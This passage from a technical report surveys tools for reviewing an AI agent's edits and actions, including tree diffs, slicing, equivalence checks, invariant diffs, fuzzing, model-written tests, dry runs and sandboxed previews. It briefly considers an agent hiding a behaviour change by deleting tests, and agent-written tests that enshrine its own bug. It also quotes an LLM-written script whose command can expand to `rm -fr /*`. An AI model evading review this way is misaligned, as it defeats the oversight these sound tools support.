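The report's accuracy depends on how well the tool matches old code with new code. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) cite a comparison in which GumTree matched some code inaccurately in 20% to 29% of file revisions, and two competing tools did no better. One cause is that GumTree allows each node only one match. In a commit to the Alluxio project, a developer replaced two copies of the same code with a single shared function. GumTree could match only one copy with the new function, so it matched the other with unrelated new code. A reviewer would have had trouble seeing that the developer was just removing duplication.

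Most research on tree diffs has aimed at shorter edit scripts, according to *Hyperparameter Optimization for AST Differencing* (2020). The assumption is that a shorter script is easier to understand, but Alikhanifard and Tsantalis show real commits in which a shorter script misrepresents what the developer did. Their tree diff tool extends RefactoringMiner, a program that recognizes common ways of reorganizing Java code. The tool allows several matches for one piece of code, follows code that moves between files and uses Java's rules to exclude senseless matches. In a test on 988 commits, it was considerably more accurate than the other tools, especially where developers had reorganized code. Its disadvantage is that someone has to adapt the approach to each programming language.

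Even a perfect tree diff describes only the edit. It doesn't show which other code the edit affects.

### Following dependencies through the program

Program slicing starts from the edited statements and traces what depends on them. A statement has a data dependency on another if it uses a value the other produced. It has a control dependency on a condition if the condition determines whether the statement runs.

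Let C be the set of edited statements. The analysis starts with I₀ = C and repeatedly adds everything that depends on a statement already in the set:

Iₖ₊₁ = Iₖ ∪ {n : n depends on some statement in Iₖ}

A program has a finite number of statements, so the set eventually stops growing. The result is the impact set, the code that the edit could affect.

In the hypotenuse function, the changed condition controls whether the calculation runs, so the impact set includes the calculation and any code that uses the returned length. A reviewer can see from this where to look, but not what goes wrong there. Slicing is more useful in the earlier discount example, where the line diff left out the checkout code in another file. A slice that covered the whole program would include the checkout's price calculation, which depends on the discount.

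The main weakness of slicing is that the impact set can grow to include most of the program. Gyori, Lahiri and Partush (2016), in *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations*, give an example of a C program that prints its name and version number. An edit makes three changes:

- It stores the newline character in a variable and passes the variable to a function, instead of passing the character directly.
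- It rewrites the expression `x ? 1 : 0` as `!!x`, which gives the same result in C.
- It passes a null character instead of a newline to the function that prints the minor version number.

Of the three changes, only the null character alters the program's behaviour, and it affects only one unedited line. But slicing treats all three as possible sources of new values. The rewritten expression partly determines whether the version numbers appear at all, so the analysis marks the code in every printing function. A reviewer would have to search nearly the whole program to find the one unedited line that is affected.

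Slicing can miss effects too. Some programs build code as text and run it, or choose which function to call only while running, and a tool that reads the source may not be able to trace what they do. SemCIA, the JavaScript tool that Hanam and colleagues built, doesn't handle these cases and doesn't model many of JavaScript's built-in functions. It also analyses one file at a time, so it would not have connected the discount to the checkout.

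### Checking whether two versions behave the same

An equivalence checker tries to establish whether two versions of a program produce the same output for every input. SymDiff, a Microsoft tool, does this for programs translated into an intermediate language called Boogie. Translators exist for C, C# and x86 machine code (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012, *SymDiff*).

The method, as Lahiri, in *Differential program verification*, describes it, is to combine both versions into one "product" program and give that to an ordinary program verifier. For the hypotenuse function, the product program would look roughly like this:

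```
old_result := old_hypLength(a, b)
new_result := new_hypLength(a, b)
assert old_result = new_result
```

If the verifier proves the last line for all inputs, the versions are equivalent. If it finds an input that breaks the rule, the reviewer gets a concrete counterexample. Here, the input (0, 4) gives 4 on the first line and `undefined` on the second. (In practice, Hanam and colleagues noted in 2019 that JavaScript had no suitable engine for this kind of check.)

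A tool that checks what a change affects has to analyse the old and new versions of the code together. *Abstract Semantic Differencing via Speculative Correlation* (Partush and Yahav, 2014) shows why with two short loops, one that prints every whole number below 2n and one that prints only the even ones. A tool that summarized each loop separately might record only that the counter stays between 0 and 2n, which is true of both, and wrongly conclude that the loops are the same.

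Partush and Yahav's method, abstract semantic differencing, steps through both versions of a program side by side and records relationships between them, such as whether a variable has the same value in each. If the two get out of step, for instance because only one has started its next loop, the tool can miss real similarities. It therefore tries different ways of lining up the next few steps and continues with the one that leaves the smallest difference. When they applied it to two versions of a function in `seq`, a Unix program that prints sequences of numbers, the code looked very different, but the analysis showed that the printed values could differ only at the end of the sequence.

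A description of this kind gives reviewers more than a yes or no. Sarker (2023) gives an example in which two versions agree whenever x is between −1290 and 1290, whatever the value of y. For the hypotenuse function, each kind of tool would report something like this:

| Tool | Report on the hypotenuse edit |
|---|---|
| Line diff | One line removed and one added |
| Tree diff | Two negations replace two comparisons with `null` |
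| Slicing | The edit may affect the calculation and any code that uses its result |
| Equivalence check | Not equivalent: (0, 4) returned 4 before and returns `undefined` now |
| Semantic difference | For numerical inputs, the results differ only if a side is zero or NaN ("not a number") |

Checking equivalence is most useful when an agent says it has only tidied the code. For other edits, a "not equivalent" result is usually expected. Lahiri notes that individual functions rarely remain equivalent after a developer adds a feature or fixes a bug, and that even reorganizing code often changes them. The tool also can't identify which differences the task required, so a reviewer still has to compare them with the request.

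SymDiff can be more informative when it checks only for inputs that the old version handles safely and the new version doesn't, rather than for any difference. In Lahiri's example, a function that copies text is edited to check for free space before reading the next character instead of afterwards. Checking the new version alone would raise false alarms, because SymDiff can't determine whether callers always supply valid memory addresses. Comparing the versions avoids this, since a bad address would make both fail. SymDiff can then prove that the edit introduces no memory errors. Lahiri reports similar automatic proofs for security fixes in snippets of about 50 to 100 lines.

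### Why no tool can settle every case

No tool can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. For any program Q, let program A return 0 immediately, and let program B run Q, discard its output and then return 0. A and B give the same result if Q eventually stops, but B never returns anything if Q runs forever. A tool that could always decide equivalence could therefore also determine whether Q ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every Q.

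A tool that has to give some answer about every program will therefore make mistakes or leave cases undecided. Abstract semantic differencing reports some differences that aren't real, but if it finds none, there are none. Other tools examine only a limited number of loop repetitions. They can find real differences but miss any that would appear only on a later repetition.

*PASDA* (2023) describes a tool that labels its uncertain answers. With time limits from 10 seconds to an hour, the tool proved whether two programs were equivalent in 61% to 74% of its test cases. It made a best guess for the rest, and was right for 70% to 75% of the equivalent pairs and 55% to 85% of the non-equivalent pairs. A reviewer needs to know which kind of answer they are reading, because a proof of equivalence can justify skipping a function, but a guess isn't enough if the function controls payments.

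Time is often the tighter limit on equivalence checking. Hanam and colleagues report that checking a single function can take from a few seconds to more than an hour, so developers generally reserve the technique for critical code.

### Using equivalence to shorten the list of effects

An equivalence checker alone can't produce a list of affected code, because a function can be equivalent in both versions and still behave differently in the running program. In the version-number example, nobody edited the function that prints the minor version, so it would pass an equivalence check. But it now receives a null character instead of a newline, so it prints something different.

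Gyori and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Their analysis follows dependencies as slicing does, but uses SymDiff to find places where the effects of an edit stop. If SymDiff proves that a function always receives the same inputs in both versions, the analysis doesn't carry the effect into that function. If SymDiff proves that an edited function returns the same results for the same inputs, the analysis doesn't carry the edit back to its callers. In the example, this removes every false alarm in unedited code and leaves only the line that prints the null character.

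The researchers tested the method on 322 edits to C programs. Of these, 164 were real changes from five GitHub projects, and 158 were artificial changes that earlier researchers had made to standard test programs. On average, the impact set was 35% smaller than with dependencies alone. The reduction ranged from 6.5% for a program that displays presentations to 77% for a library that generates tests.

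The method removes only code that it can prove the edit doesn't affect, so the smaller set shouldn't miss more effects, assuming the edit doesn't make the program run forever. But Gyori and colleagues didn't measure how much of the remaining code the edit actually affected. Some of it was probably unaffected, since the tool counts every statement in an edited function as affected.

The full analysis typically took 19 times as long as following dependencies alone, and it didn't finish within an hour on the largest program, which had about 6,200 lines. Users can stop it early and still get a valid but longer list. Checking only the edited functions took about nine times as long as following dependencies alone and shortened the list by 22% on average. On the largest program, it took about 13 minutes and shortened the list by 32%. Computers and verifiers have improved since 2016, but an analysis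 that takes minutes would still suit a pull request waiting for review better than an approval request that holds up an agent.

### Adding language models

Dependency analysis doesn't account for why someone made an edit, so it can't show which connections matter. A language model given the bug report and the edit might predict this better.

GPT-5 on its own did badly at predicting what a code change affects. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) gave it the main edit from each of 40 commits and asked which other code would have to change as a result. For at least half of the commits, it correctly named none of that code. It did slightly better when shown the text of the edit instead of only the name of the edited code.

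The same researchers then built katIA, which gives a language model a list of code that an edit may affect, produced by ordinary static analysis, and asks it to remove false entries and add missing ones. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) reports a test of katIA on 263 commits from 22 Java projects. In the table, precision is the share of listed code that the edit affected, and recall is the share of affected code that the list included.

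| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 15.8% | 23.5% |
| Static analysis, then one model prompt | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Static analysis, then three specialized agents | 32.9% | 33.8% |

At these rates, if an edit affected ten pieces of code, static analysis alone would list about 15 pieces, two of them correctly. The three-agent version would list about ten, three of them correctly, and would miss seven that were affected. That is an improvement, but a reviewer still could not trust the entries on the list or assume that code missing from it was unaffected.

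The test may understate how much such tools can help a reviewer. It counts code as affected only if developers changed it in the same commit because of the main edit. In the discount example, the checkout code charges the wrong amount even though nobody edited it, so a tool that flagged it would score lower on precision. The researchers also had trouble identifying affected code. When three of them labelled the same 100 commits, their lists of affected code overlapped by only 51% on average.

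The static stage covered only direct connections, such as the functions that call the edited one. The model in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, couldn't open the rest of the project and is much weaker than current models. A newer model that could explore the code might do considerably better, but its answers could still vary between runs. With a single prompt, Gemini gave the same list in all three runs for 262 of the 263 commits, while GPT-5.4 Mini did so for only 57.

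Language models may be more useful for proving equivalence, because other software can check a proof. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs, written in two small languages designed for the test. When the models explained their answers freely, each reached the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs. When they had to write formal proofs without feedback, a proof checker accepted 36% of the weakest model's proofs and 94% of the strongest's.

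One pair of programs shows why a convincing explanation isn't enough. Both draw a row of a fractal image, and one is an optimized version of the other. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 both correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent and gave plausible arguments. But Opus wrongly claimed that two coordinates had the same values in both programs each time they reached the top of the main loop. The original resets the coordinates at the end of each pixel and the optimized version resets them at the start of the next, so a coordinate could be 0 in one program and 5 in the other at that point. A reviewer would practically have had to redo the proof to notice the error.

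When the models received the checker's feedback on which steps had failed, the share of accepted proofs rose from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. The models were less reliable as their own checkers, accepting 27 of 411 individual claims that a separate solver had refuted.

These programs were small, and every pair was equivalent, so the test doesn't show how often models would notice a real difference. But it suggests a better way to handle an agent's claim that it has only tidied the code, which is to have the agent supply a proof that the code's behavior is unchanged and have independent software check it. No valid proof exists for the hypotenuse function, so the agent could not pass the check, however sensible its explanation sounded.

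### Whether reviewers find more bugs

Hanam and colleagues tested whether information about affected code helps people review edits. They suspected that ordinary impact analysis, which follows data and control dependencies from every line in a line diff, would give reviewers too many false alarms. For example, if a developer moves a function's opening brace to the next line, the line diff marks the start of the function as changed. The analysis must then treat the function's return value as changed and flag every value that comes from it.

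SemCIA starts from a tree diff instead, which ignores the moved brace. It also divides the results into four views, showing changes to variables, values, function calls and conditions, so a reviewer can look at one kind at a time. The researchers ran the tool on about 2,000 commits from three JavaScript projects and counted the dependencies it reported from each kind of diff. In the last column, the extra dependencies from the line diff count as false alarms.

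| Kind of change | Starting from a tree diff | Starting from a line diff | False alarms with the line diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 5,234 | 10,190 | 49% |
| Values | 17,910 | 24,863 | 28% |
| Function calls | 509 | 696 | 27% |
| Conditions | 3,809 | 4,932 | 23% |

The paper's abstract and introduction give different ranges for the reduction in false alarms, but these are its detailed counts. They are based on the assumption that the tree diff is always right, so the true number of false alarms could be higher.

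The researchers then recruited eight graduate students and three professional developers to review edits to unfamiliar code. They planted bugs and told participants which kind to look for. In another task, participants had to find every place in the file that called a function whose behaviour had changed. Each person used three displays: a line diff, a line diff with ordinary impact analysis, and a line diff with SemCIA. Participants had seven minutes for each review.

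Ordinary impact analysis gave no statistically significant benefit over the line diff. In one task, 60% of participants found the bug with the line diff alone, but nobody found it with the impact analysis added. SemCIA did much better on three of the four tasks. The ranges below cover the three edits that participants reviewed.

| Task | Reduction in average search time with SemCIA, compared with the line diff |
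|---|---|
| Find a new variable that hides another with the same name (scope conflict) | 46–75% |
| Find a missing or misplaced argument in a function call | 76–84% |
| Find the calls to functions whose behaviour changed | 29–59% |
| Find an incorrect condition | No clear difference |

People also found more with SemCIA. On the hardest version of the function-call task, they found 29% of the calls with the line diff, 42% with ordinary impact analysis and all of them with SemCIA.

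The study was small, with only two to five reviews for each combination of edit, task and display. The tasks also suited the tool, because participants knew what kind of problem to look for and SemCIA had a view designed for each kind. A reviewer checking an agent's edit usually has no such hint and might have to go through all four views, which would take back some of the time saved.

Even so, the comparison suggests that a display of effects with too many false alarms can be no better than a diff. Ordinary impact analysis and SemCIA ran on the same underlying software and appeared in similar displays. SemCIA had fewer false entries and kept unrelated effects apart, though the study can't show which mattered more. Lahiri cites a similar experience with bug-finding tools, whose users get discouraged after a few "dumb warnings". If reviewers of an agent's edits learn that most listed effects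 are false, they will probably stop reading the list, including the true entries.

Hanam and colleagues think SemCIA didn't help with incorrect conditions because these were already easy to find in the line diff. Some participants said the tool made this task harder by hiding the surrounding code. The hypotenuse bug is an incorrect condition. SemCIA would highlight the changed check and the code it controls, but a reviewer would still have to work out that zero now counts as a missing side. An equivalence checker's counterexample would show them this, but the study didn't test a display that included one.

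## Does running both versions reveal more than reading them?

A reviewer can find the bug in the hypotenuse function without proving anything about it, by running the old and new versions on the same inputs:

| Call | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| `hypLength(3, 4)` | 5 | 5 |
| `hypLength(6, 8)` | 10 | 10 |
| `hypLength(0, 4)` | 4 | `undefined` |

The last row shows the bug even to someone who doesn't know how JavaScript treats zero. Software engineers call this method differential testing. It works on code that static analysis can't follow, and it reports only differences that really occurred, but someone has to choose inputs that expose them.

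For a set of test inputs T, the comparison finds

D = {x ∈ T : old(x) ≠ new(x)}.

A single entry in D proves that the behaviour changed. An empty D proves nothing about inputs outside T.

### Likely invariants

A project's tests may call one function thousands of times, which gives a reviewer too many results to compare. Those results can be summarized as likely invariants, which are properties that held in every recorded run, such as "the result is never negative". The tool Daikon infers them from the values that variables have when a function starts and finishes. From the first two calls in the table, such a tool might infer that the result is larger than either side. It might also infer that the second side is always longer than the first, which is true of those two calls only by coincidence.

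*Semantics-Assisted Code Review* (Menarini, Yan and Griswold, 2017) presents GETTY, a review tool that shows how an edit changes a program's likely invariants. The tool marks removed invariants in red and new ones in green, like a line diff, and omits unchanged ones.

Invariants can change because the code changed or because the tests did. GETTY separates the two causes by running different combinations:

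| Effect to isolate | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| The whole edit | Old code, old tests | New code, new tests |
| Code changes only | Old code, all tests | New code, all tests |
| Test changes, on the old code | Old code, old tests | Old code, new tests |
| Test changes, on the new code | New code, old tests | New code, new tests |

The "code changes only" comparison uses every old and new test that compiles, so an agent couldn't hide a change in behaviour from it just by deleting the test that covered that behaviour.

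### The GSON bug

GSON is a Google-sponsored Java library that converts objects to and from JSON, a common text format for data. In September 2009, its developers changed the `equals` method so that it could compare whole numbers of different types. In simplified form, the new code was:

```
if both values are whole numbers:
    return toLong(this.value) == toLong(other.value)
```

Java's `Long` type has 64 bits, while its `BigInteger` type can hold much larger numbers. Converting a `BigInteger` to a `Long` keeps only the lowest 64 bits, so 2⁶⁴ + 5 becomes 5. The new code therefore treated 2⁶⁴ + 5 and 5 as equal.

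The edit passed review. Almost two years later, the developers added a test that compared those two numbers, and it failed. They eventually decided that a fix wasn't worthwhile and changed the test to expect the wrong answer.

When Menarini and colleagues ran GETTY on the 2009 edit, it listed this new invariant for the whole-number comparison:

`result = false → this.value is a Long`

In every recorded run where the comparison found two whole numbers unequal, the first number was a `Long`. This pattern is strange because 3 and 4 are unequal whatever their type. The researchers investigated it with a test that used large `BigInteger` values, and the test failed.

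The new code correctly returns `false` for 3 and 4 as ordinary `Integer` values, so the invariant held only because the tests had never tried such a case. It pointed to a gap in the tests that included the bug, but it didn't describe the bug itself.

The comparison for decimals had an even simpler invariant, `result = true`, which meant no test had compared two unequal decimals. The researchers wrote a test that did and found a second bug, affecting very large decimals, that the project's developers had never discovered.

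A standard coverage report, which lists the lines that tests have run, would not have revealed either gap. The tests had compared whole numbers 16 times and decimals 30 times, so the report would have marked both lines as tested.

The researchers already knew about the whole-number bug when they examined the 2009 edit, so the clue was easier to recognize. The decimal bug is better evidence for the method because nobody knew about it beforehand.

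### GETTY's results

Menarini and colleagues then used GETTY to examine 100 commits (saved sets of edits) from six Java projects. Each commit changed only tests, and a coverage tool reported that the tests reached every branch of the code. The researchers found 32 commits with insufficient tests. They wrongly classified the tests in 4 commits as insufficient because of coincidental invariants, and 20 commits produced too few invariants to judge.

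They also took one known bug from each project and looked at the edit that introduced it. GETTY's output gave useful clues to four of the six bugs, between 1 and 158 days before anyone reported them. It missed the other two, one of which had gone unnoticed for six years, because Daikon didn't infer invariants about the contents of strings.

GSON's tests took 13 seconds to run, but inferring the invariants for GETTY took more than three hours on one computer. Spreading the work over 16 processors made it about 13 times faster. Even so, GETTY, like the slower static analyses, would suit a pull request better than an approval request.

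Eighteen programmers, mostly graduate students, also reviewed three GSON commits in pairs. Six pairs used GETTY and three used GitHub's ordinary diff.

The pairs using GETTY usually started from a function whose invariants had changed, guessed at the reason, and read the code to check their guess. In one commit, the invariants for an error-handling branch contained a single value. A reviewer suspected that only one test reached the branch and confirmed it in the test file.

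The pairs without GETTY read widely through the diff to work out what the old and new code did. They got tired, made mistakes and sometimes gave up. The commit had changed the behaviour of two functions by changing the values they received, but one reviewer assumed they still worked because nobody had edited them.

All six GETTY pairs noticed that the first commit lacked tests, but only one of the three other pairs did. That difference could easily be luck. If two of the nine pairs would have missed the problem with any tool, there was a 1 in 12 chance that both would be in the group of three. The GETTY pairs may also have done better because the researchers trained them and answered their questions during the reviews. Experience doesn't explain the difference, since two of the three pairs without GETTY were in the most experienced category.

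The only pair of novices used GETTY and struggled with the third commit because they couldn't interpret some of the invariants. Reading a rule such as `result = false → this.value is a Long` takes some practice, and recognizing it as suspicious takes more practice.

### Using a fuzzer to find more inputs

GETTY depends on the project's own tests for inputs. *Enhancing Code Review through Fuzzing and Likely Invariants* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2025) describes FuzzSight, which gets its inputs from a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied inputs, usually to make software crash. FuzzSight uses the inputs that don't cause a crash. It runs each one through both versions, records the variables near the edited code and infers a set of invariants for each version.

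It then measures how far apart the two sets are. For sets U and V, one of its four measures is

distance = 1 − 2|U ∩ V| / (|U| + |V|).

Two sets of ten invariants with eight in common have a distance of 0.2. FuzzSight flags a piece of code if at least two of the measures show a cluster of inputs with a distance above zero.

The researchers tested FuzzSight on 18 commits that had introduced regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work. FuzzSight could detect a bug only if the fuzzers' inputs reached the relevant code, which happened for 16 of the commits. It flagged the buggy code in 12 of those.

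The researchers also ran three static security scanners on the same commits. The scanners flagged the right block of code for only 6% of the bugs, compared with 61% for FuzzSight with the best of three fuzzers and 17% with the worst. But these scanners look mainly for known patterns of insecure code, so they are a weak baseline for regressions.

FuzzSight also flagged harmless edits in 5 of the 12 commits where it found the bug. Some of these false alarms occurred because the bug's effects had spread to other code. Grouping connected code reduced the number to 2.

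Every commit in the test contained a bug, so the results don't show how often FuzzSight would flag a bug-free commit. It would probably flag most new features, because they are supposed to change behaviour. The researchers also used their knowledge of which lines were faulty to choose where to record variables. Generating inputs took 36 processor-hours for each program with each fuzzer. The researchers didn't test whether the flags helped reviewers.

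### Tests written for one edit

A language model can read an edit and write tests aimed at it, which is usually faster than waiting for a fuzzer to find the right input. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that generates up to 40 short tests for a pull request and runs them on the old and new code. If the outputs differ, a model compares the difference with the pull request's description and discussion and classifies it as intended or unintended.

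One pull request to SciPy, a scientific computing library, was supposed to let a function accept more kinds of arrays. Testora found that the function's result for the same 14 numbers had changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description called for a different result, so Testora reported a regression, and the developers later confirmed and fixed it.

Testora found 19 regressions in four widely used Python projects. It also found 11 edits that had fixed a bug by accident. Checking a pull request took about 12 minutes and cost $0.003 in model fees.

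Deciding which differences were intended was the less reliable step. In a test on 164 differences, 25 of them unintended, GPT-4o-mini caught 15 of the unintended ones (60%) and missed 10. It also raised about 11 false alarms, so 58% of its warnings were correct. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models.

Often the tests never reach the edited code. A library may let outside programs call only some of its functions, and the edited function may not be one of them. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) traces calls backwards from the edited function to one that a test can call. It also shows the model which edited lines its tests haven't run yet. It exposed a difference between the two versions in 350 of 439 pull requests, compared with 251 for Testora using the same newer model. For one single-line edit, every test that Testora generated had failed because it didn't load the function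 correctly.

Most of the extra differences were harmless. In 70 pull requests, only the new tool found a difference. Testora's classifier labeled seven of these as regressions, and Hu and colleagues confirmed five. A reviewer who saw every difference would therefore spend most of their time on changes the developer had wanted.

### Asking whether a change was expected

Meta tried this approach on its own systems, looking for tests that passed on the old code and failed on the new (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*). In the more successful of the two main methods, a model infers what an edit is for and lists ways it could go wrong. It then creates faulty versions of the old code with those mistakes and writes tests to detect them. The system runs these tests on the real edit.

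Of 22,126 tests from five methods, 231 passed on the old version and failed on the new one. Most such failures are false alarms, caused by a faulty test or a change the engineer wanted. Models and fixed rules helped filter these out, cutting human checking by about 70%.

Over about six weeks in 2025, the team asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The paper doesn't report how many bugs the system missed.

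Becker and colleagues found that engineers answered faster when they didn't have to read test code. In the first message, the team described the change in behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether this was expected. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes, so the team could accept sending more false alarms. Engineers took much longer to judge changes to the order of items in a large data structure.

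The same question would work well for the hypotenuse function. The reviewer would be told that `hypLength(0, 4)` used to return 4 and now returns `undefined`, and asked whether that is expected. A novice could answer without learning to read invariants. But Meta's engineers were answering questions about edits they had submitted themselves. Someone reviewing an agent's edit may not know the code well enough to say what it should do, especially if the request didn't cover that case.

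### Untested inputs and agent-written tests

All these tools can miss a difference if they never try the right input. Suppose a tool tests `hypLength` on whole-number sides picked at random from 0 to 999. The edit changes the result only if at least one side is zero, so the chance that n tests all miss the bug is

(999/1000)²ⁿ.

With 100 tests, that is about 82%. A person or model that reads `!a` and knows that JavaScript treats zero as false would try zero first. It therefore helps to read the code when choosing what to run, and then to run it to check that the reader understood it correctly.

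Tests that run every edited line can still miss a bug. GSON's tests, for example, ran the faulty comparison 16 times without exposing the bug. A report of "no differences found" is more informative if it also lists the inputs, so a reviewer can see that none of them was zero.

An agent that writes both the edit and the tests can repeat a mistake from the edit in the tests, just as it can in a specification. It may never test zero, or it may test zero and treat the new result as correct.

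Some test generators treat the new result as correct. The agent built in *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) uses the new code as the specification and writes tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one. It succeeded for 383 of 426 pull requests (89.9%). For the hypotenuse edit, a test expecting `hypLength(0, 4)` to return `undefined` would count as a success, and it would then fail if anyone fixed the bug. The 426 pull requests were real fixes that developers had already accepted, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the new code is wrong.

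Even with good code, one set of tests often leaves gaps. Four evaluators compared 70 of the agent's tests with the developers' own. On average, they judged that the developers' tests covered something the agent's missed in 78% of cases, and that the agent's tests covered something the developers' missed in 64%.

*ExecCritic* (2026) takes the opposite approach to ADAPT. Its instructions require the test-writing agent to support each expected result with evidence from the reported issue, the documentation or existing tests. The agent may look at the code only as much as it needs to write a working test. These rules make the agent less likely to copy a mistake from the code, but it can still misread the request.

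Showing reviewers the old and new outputs also offers some protection. A change from 4 to `undefined` looks wrong even if the agent's test expects `undefined` and passes.

Running both versions can also miss a difference if the comparison doesn't record it. The tool that Hu and colleagues built compares outputs and errors, so it would treat two versions as identical if they printed the same result, even if the new one also deleted a customer's files.

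## Can effects on files, databases and cloud systems be previewed?

An agent may delete database rows, resize servers, move files or change who can open them. These actions don't produce a new version of a program to compare with the old one, but reviewers can often see their effects in advance. Some systems calculate the effects on request, and some tools perform the action on a copy. Where neither is possible, a language model can predict the result.

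A preview tool predicts an action's effects from its own version of how the action works and its record of the system's state. The prediction can be wrong because the tool misrepresents the action, because its record was wrong, or because the state changes before the action runs.

### Dry runs

A dry run reports the changes an operation would make without making them. For example, `terraform plan` reads the current settings of the resources Terraform manages, compares them with the user's configuration, and lists the actions that would make the two match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*.

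Some values don't exist until Terraform carries out the plan. In a sample plan from HashiCorp, Terraform will generate a random name of two words joined by a hyphen. The plan shows the number of words and the hyphen, but has `(known after apply)` in place of the name. The missing name is harmless here, but if other resources depend on an unknown value, Terraform may list changes to them that turn out to be unnecessary. Spacelift's *terraform plan shows changes that are not applied*, a support note from a company that sells software for managing Terraform, describes a plan that listed four changes, of which Terraform made only one.

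The person or agent running the preview can also narrow it. The option `-refresh=false` makes Terraform skip reading the current settings, and HashiCorp warns that this can make the plan incomplete or incorrect. The option `-target` limits the plan to the chosen resources and whatever they depend on. A reviewer who receives a plan from an agent therefore needs to see the command that produced it.

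Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of servers, handles a dry run almost like a real request. According to *KEP-576* (2018), the feature's design document, the Kubernetes server fills in default settings, validates the request and lets plug-ins called admission controllers modify or reject it. It then returns the finished object without storing it. The server leaves out the object's unique identifier and any randomly generated name, because a real run would produce different ones.

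An admission controller may be an outside program with effects of its own. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server processes a dry run only if all the controllers involved declare that they have no side effects in dry runs. Otherwise the server rejects the request, so the reviewer at least knows there is no preview.

A Kubernetes dry run stops before the server stores the object, but much of the work happens afterward, when other programs react to what the server has stored. If an agent asks to delete a namespace (a named group that holds an application's programs and settings), the dry run accurately reports that the namespace would be deleted. It leaves out most of the damage because it doesn't list the namespace's contents, which a separate program removes after a real request.

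Other dry runs check even less. The Kubernetes command-line tool has a client-side mode that only prints the object it would send, without contacting the server to check it. Many commands for Amazon's cloud servers have a dry-run option that checks only whether the user has permission. A reviewer who reads "dry run succeeded" therefore needs to know what the dry run checked.

### A database delete that cascades

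Databases can often give a fuller preview, because they can run an action and then undo it. A transaction groups statements so that the database either keeps all their changes (a commit) or discards them all (a rollback). Other users normally can't see the changes before the commit.

Suppose an agent working for a wholesaler asks to run `DELETE FROM suppliers WHERE status = 'inactive'`. Each product in the database refers to a supplier, and each line of an order refers to a product. The database's designer set both references to cascade, so deleting a row also deletes every row that refers to it. Contracts also refer to suppliers, but the designer set that reference to go blank when the supplier is deleted, so the contract stays.

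To preview the command, software can start a transaction, count the rows in each table, run the delete, count again and roll back:

| Table | Rows before | Rows after | Rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `suppliers` | 400 | 388 | 12 (directly) |
| `products` | 9,200 | 8,860 | 340 (through `suppliers`) |
| `order_lines` | 310,000 | 291,400 | 18,600 (through `products`) |
| `contracts` | 600 | 600 | 0 |

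The command would remove 18,952 rows, only 12 of them directly. A simpler preview that counted just the inactive suppliers would show 12. The PostgreSQL database would also report `DELETE 12` after running the command, because its count leaves out cascaded deletions. A reviewer who saw only that number would expect a small cleanup and miss what the table shows, that the company would lose 6% of its order lines.

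Even this table misses an effect. If 25 contracts were with the deleted suppliers, the number of contracts stays the same, but those 25 no longer record their supplier. The preview has to compare the contents of the rows as well as count them to find that change.

The software could also keep the transaction open during the review and commit it if the reviewer approves, so the database would keep exactly the deletions the reviewer saw. But an open transaction locks the rows it has changed, so anyone else who needs to update them has to wait until the review ends. Rolling back and running the command again after approval avoids the wait. However, if a colleague marks another supplier inactive in the meantime, the second run deletes 13 suppliers, along with products and order lines that weren't in the preview.

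### Running a command on a copy of the files

An overlay file system can do something similar for files. It places an empty layer on top of the real files. A program reads the real version of a file unless the top layer has a newer one. When the program changes a file, the new version goes into the top layer, and when it deletes a file, the overlay adds a marker that hides the original. The real files stay as they were, and the top layer records the changes.

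Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, present `try`, a tool that runs Linux commands this way. It lists the changes and asks the user whether to apply them. In one example, a language model has written a script, `delete.sh`, to clean up the folder that contains it:

```
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

The part inside `$( )` is supposed to produce the path of the script's folder. But if the user starts the script with `sh delete.sh`, there is no folder name to extract, so the `cd` step fails and the expression produces nothing. The command then becomes `rm -fr /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete. Few reviewers would spot this by reading the command. With `try`, they would see `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)` before losing any files.

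A dry run depends on code that correctly describes what the command would do. `try` runs the command on the copy, so the list contains observed effects. If the user accepts them, `try` applies the recorded changes to the real file system without rerunning the command, so a command that behaves differently each time can't produce a new result. YoloFS and Caper, the systems from earlier sections that stage or undo an agent's changes, also rely on observed effects.

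Lamprou and colleagues compared `try` with the built-in dry runs of five commands. For three, the reported effects were identical. For `rename`, `try` listed a deletion and a creation instead of a new name, which is equivalent. When `rsync`, a program that copies files, also kept a log file, its own dry run left out effects that `try` captured. The built-in dry runs took 0.03 seconds on average and `try` took 0.26, which is still fast enough for an approval request, though a slow command will also be slow to preview with `try`.

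Users of `try` often discarded changes because a command had written outside the expected folder or affected more files than expected. For example, `chmod +x *` makes every file in a folder executable, not just the script the user had in mind. Such mistakes are easier to see in a list of affected files than in the command.

The tool protects against accidents but not against programs designed to escape it. Its lists can also be too long to read, so an add-on uses a language model to summarize them.

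### Undo, and why it doesn't work for email

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people usually find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that produces it. Their software therefore lets an agent act and lets the user undo the action afterwards. For files, it saves earlier versions with Git, the version-control program. For databases, it can either hold a transaction open or commit the change and use a language model to write an operation that reverses it.

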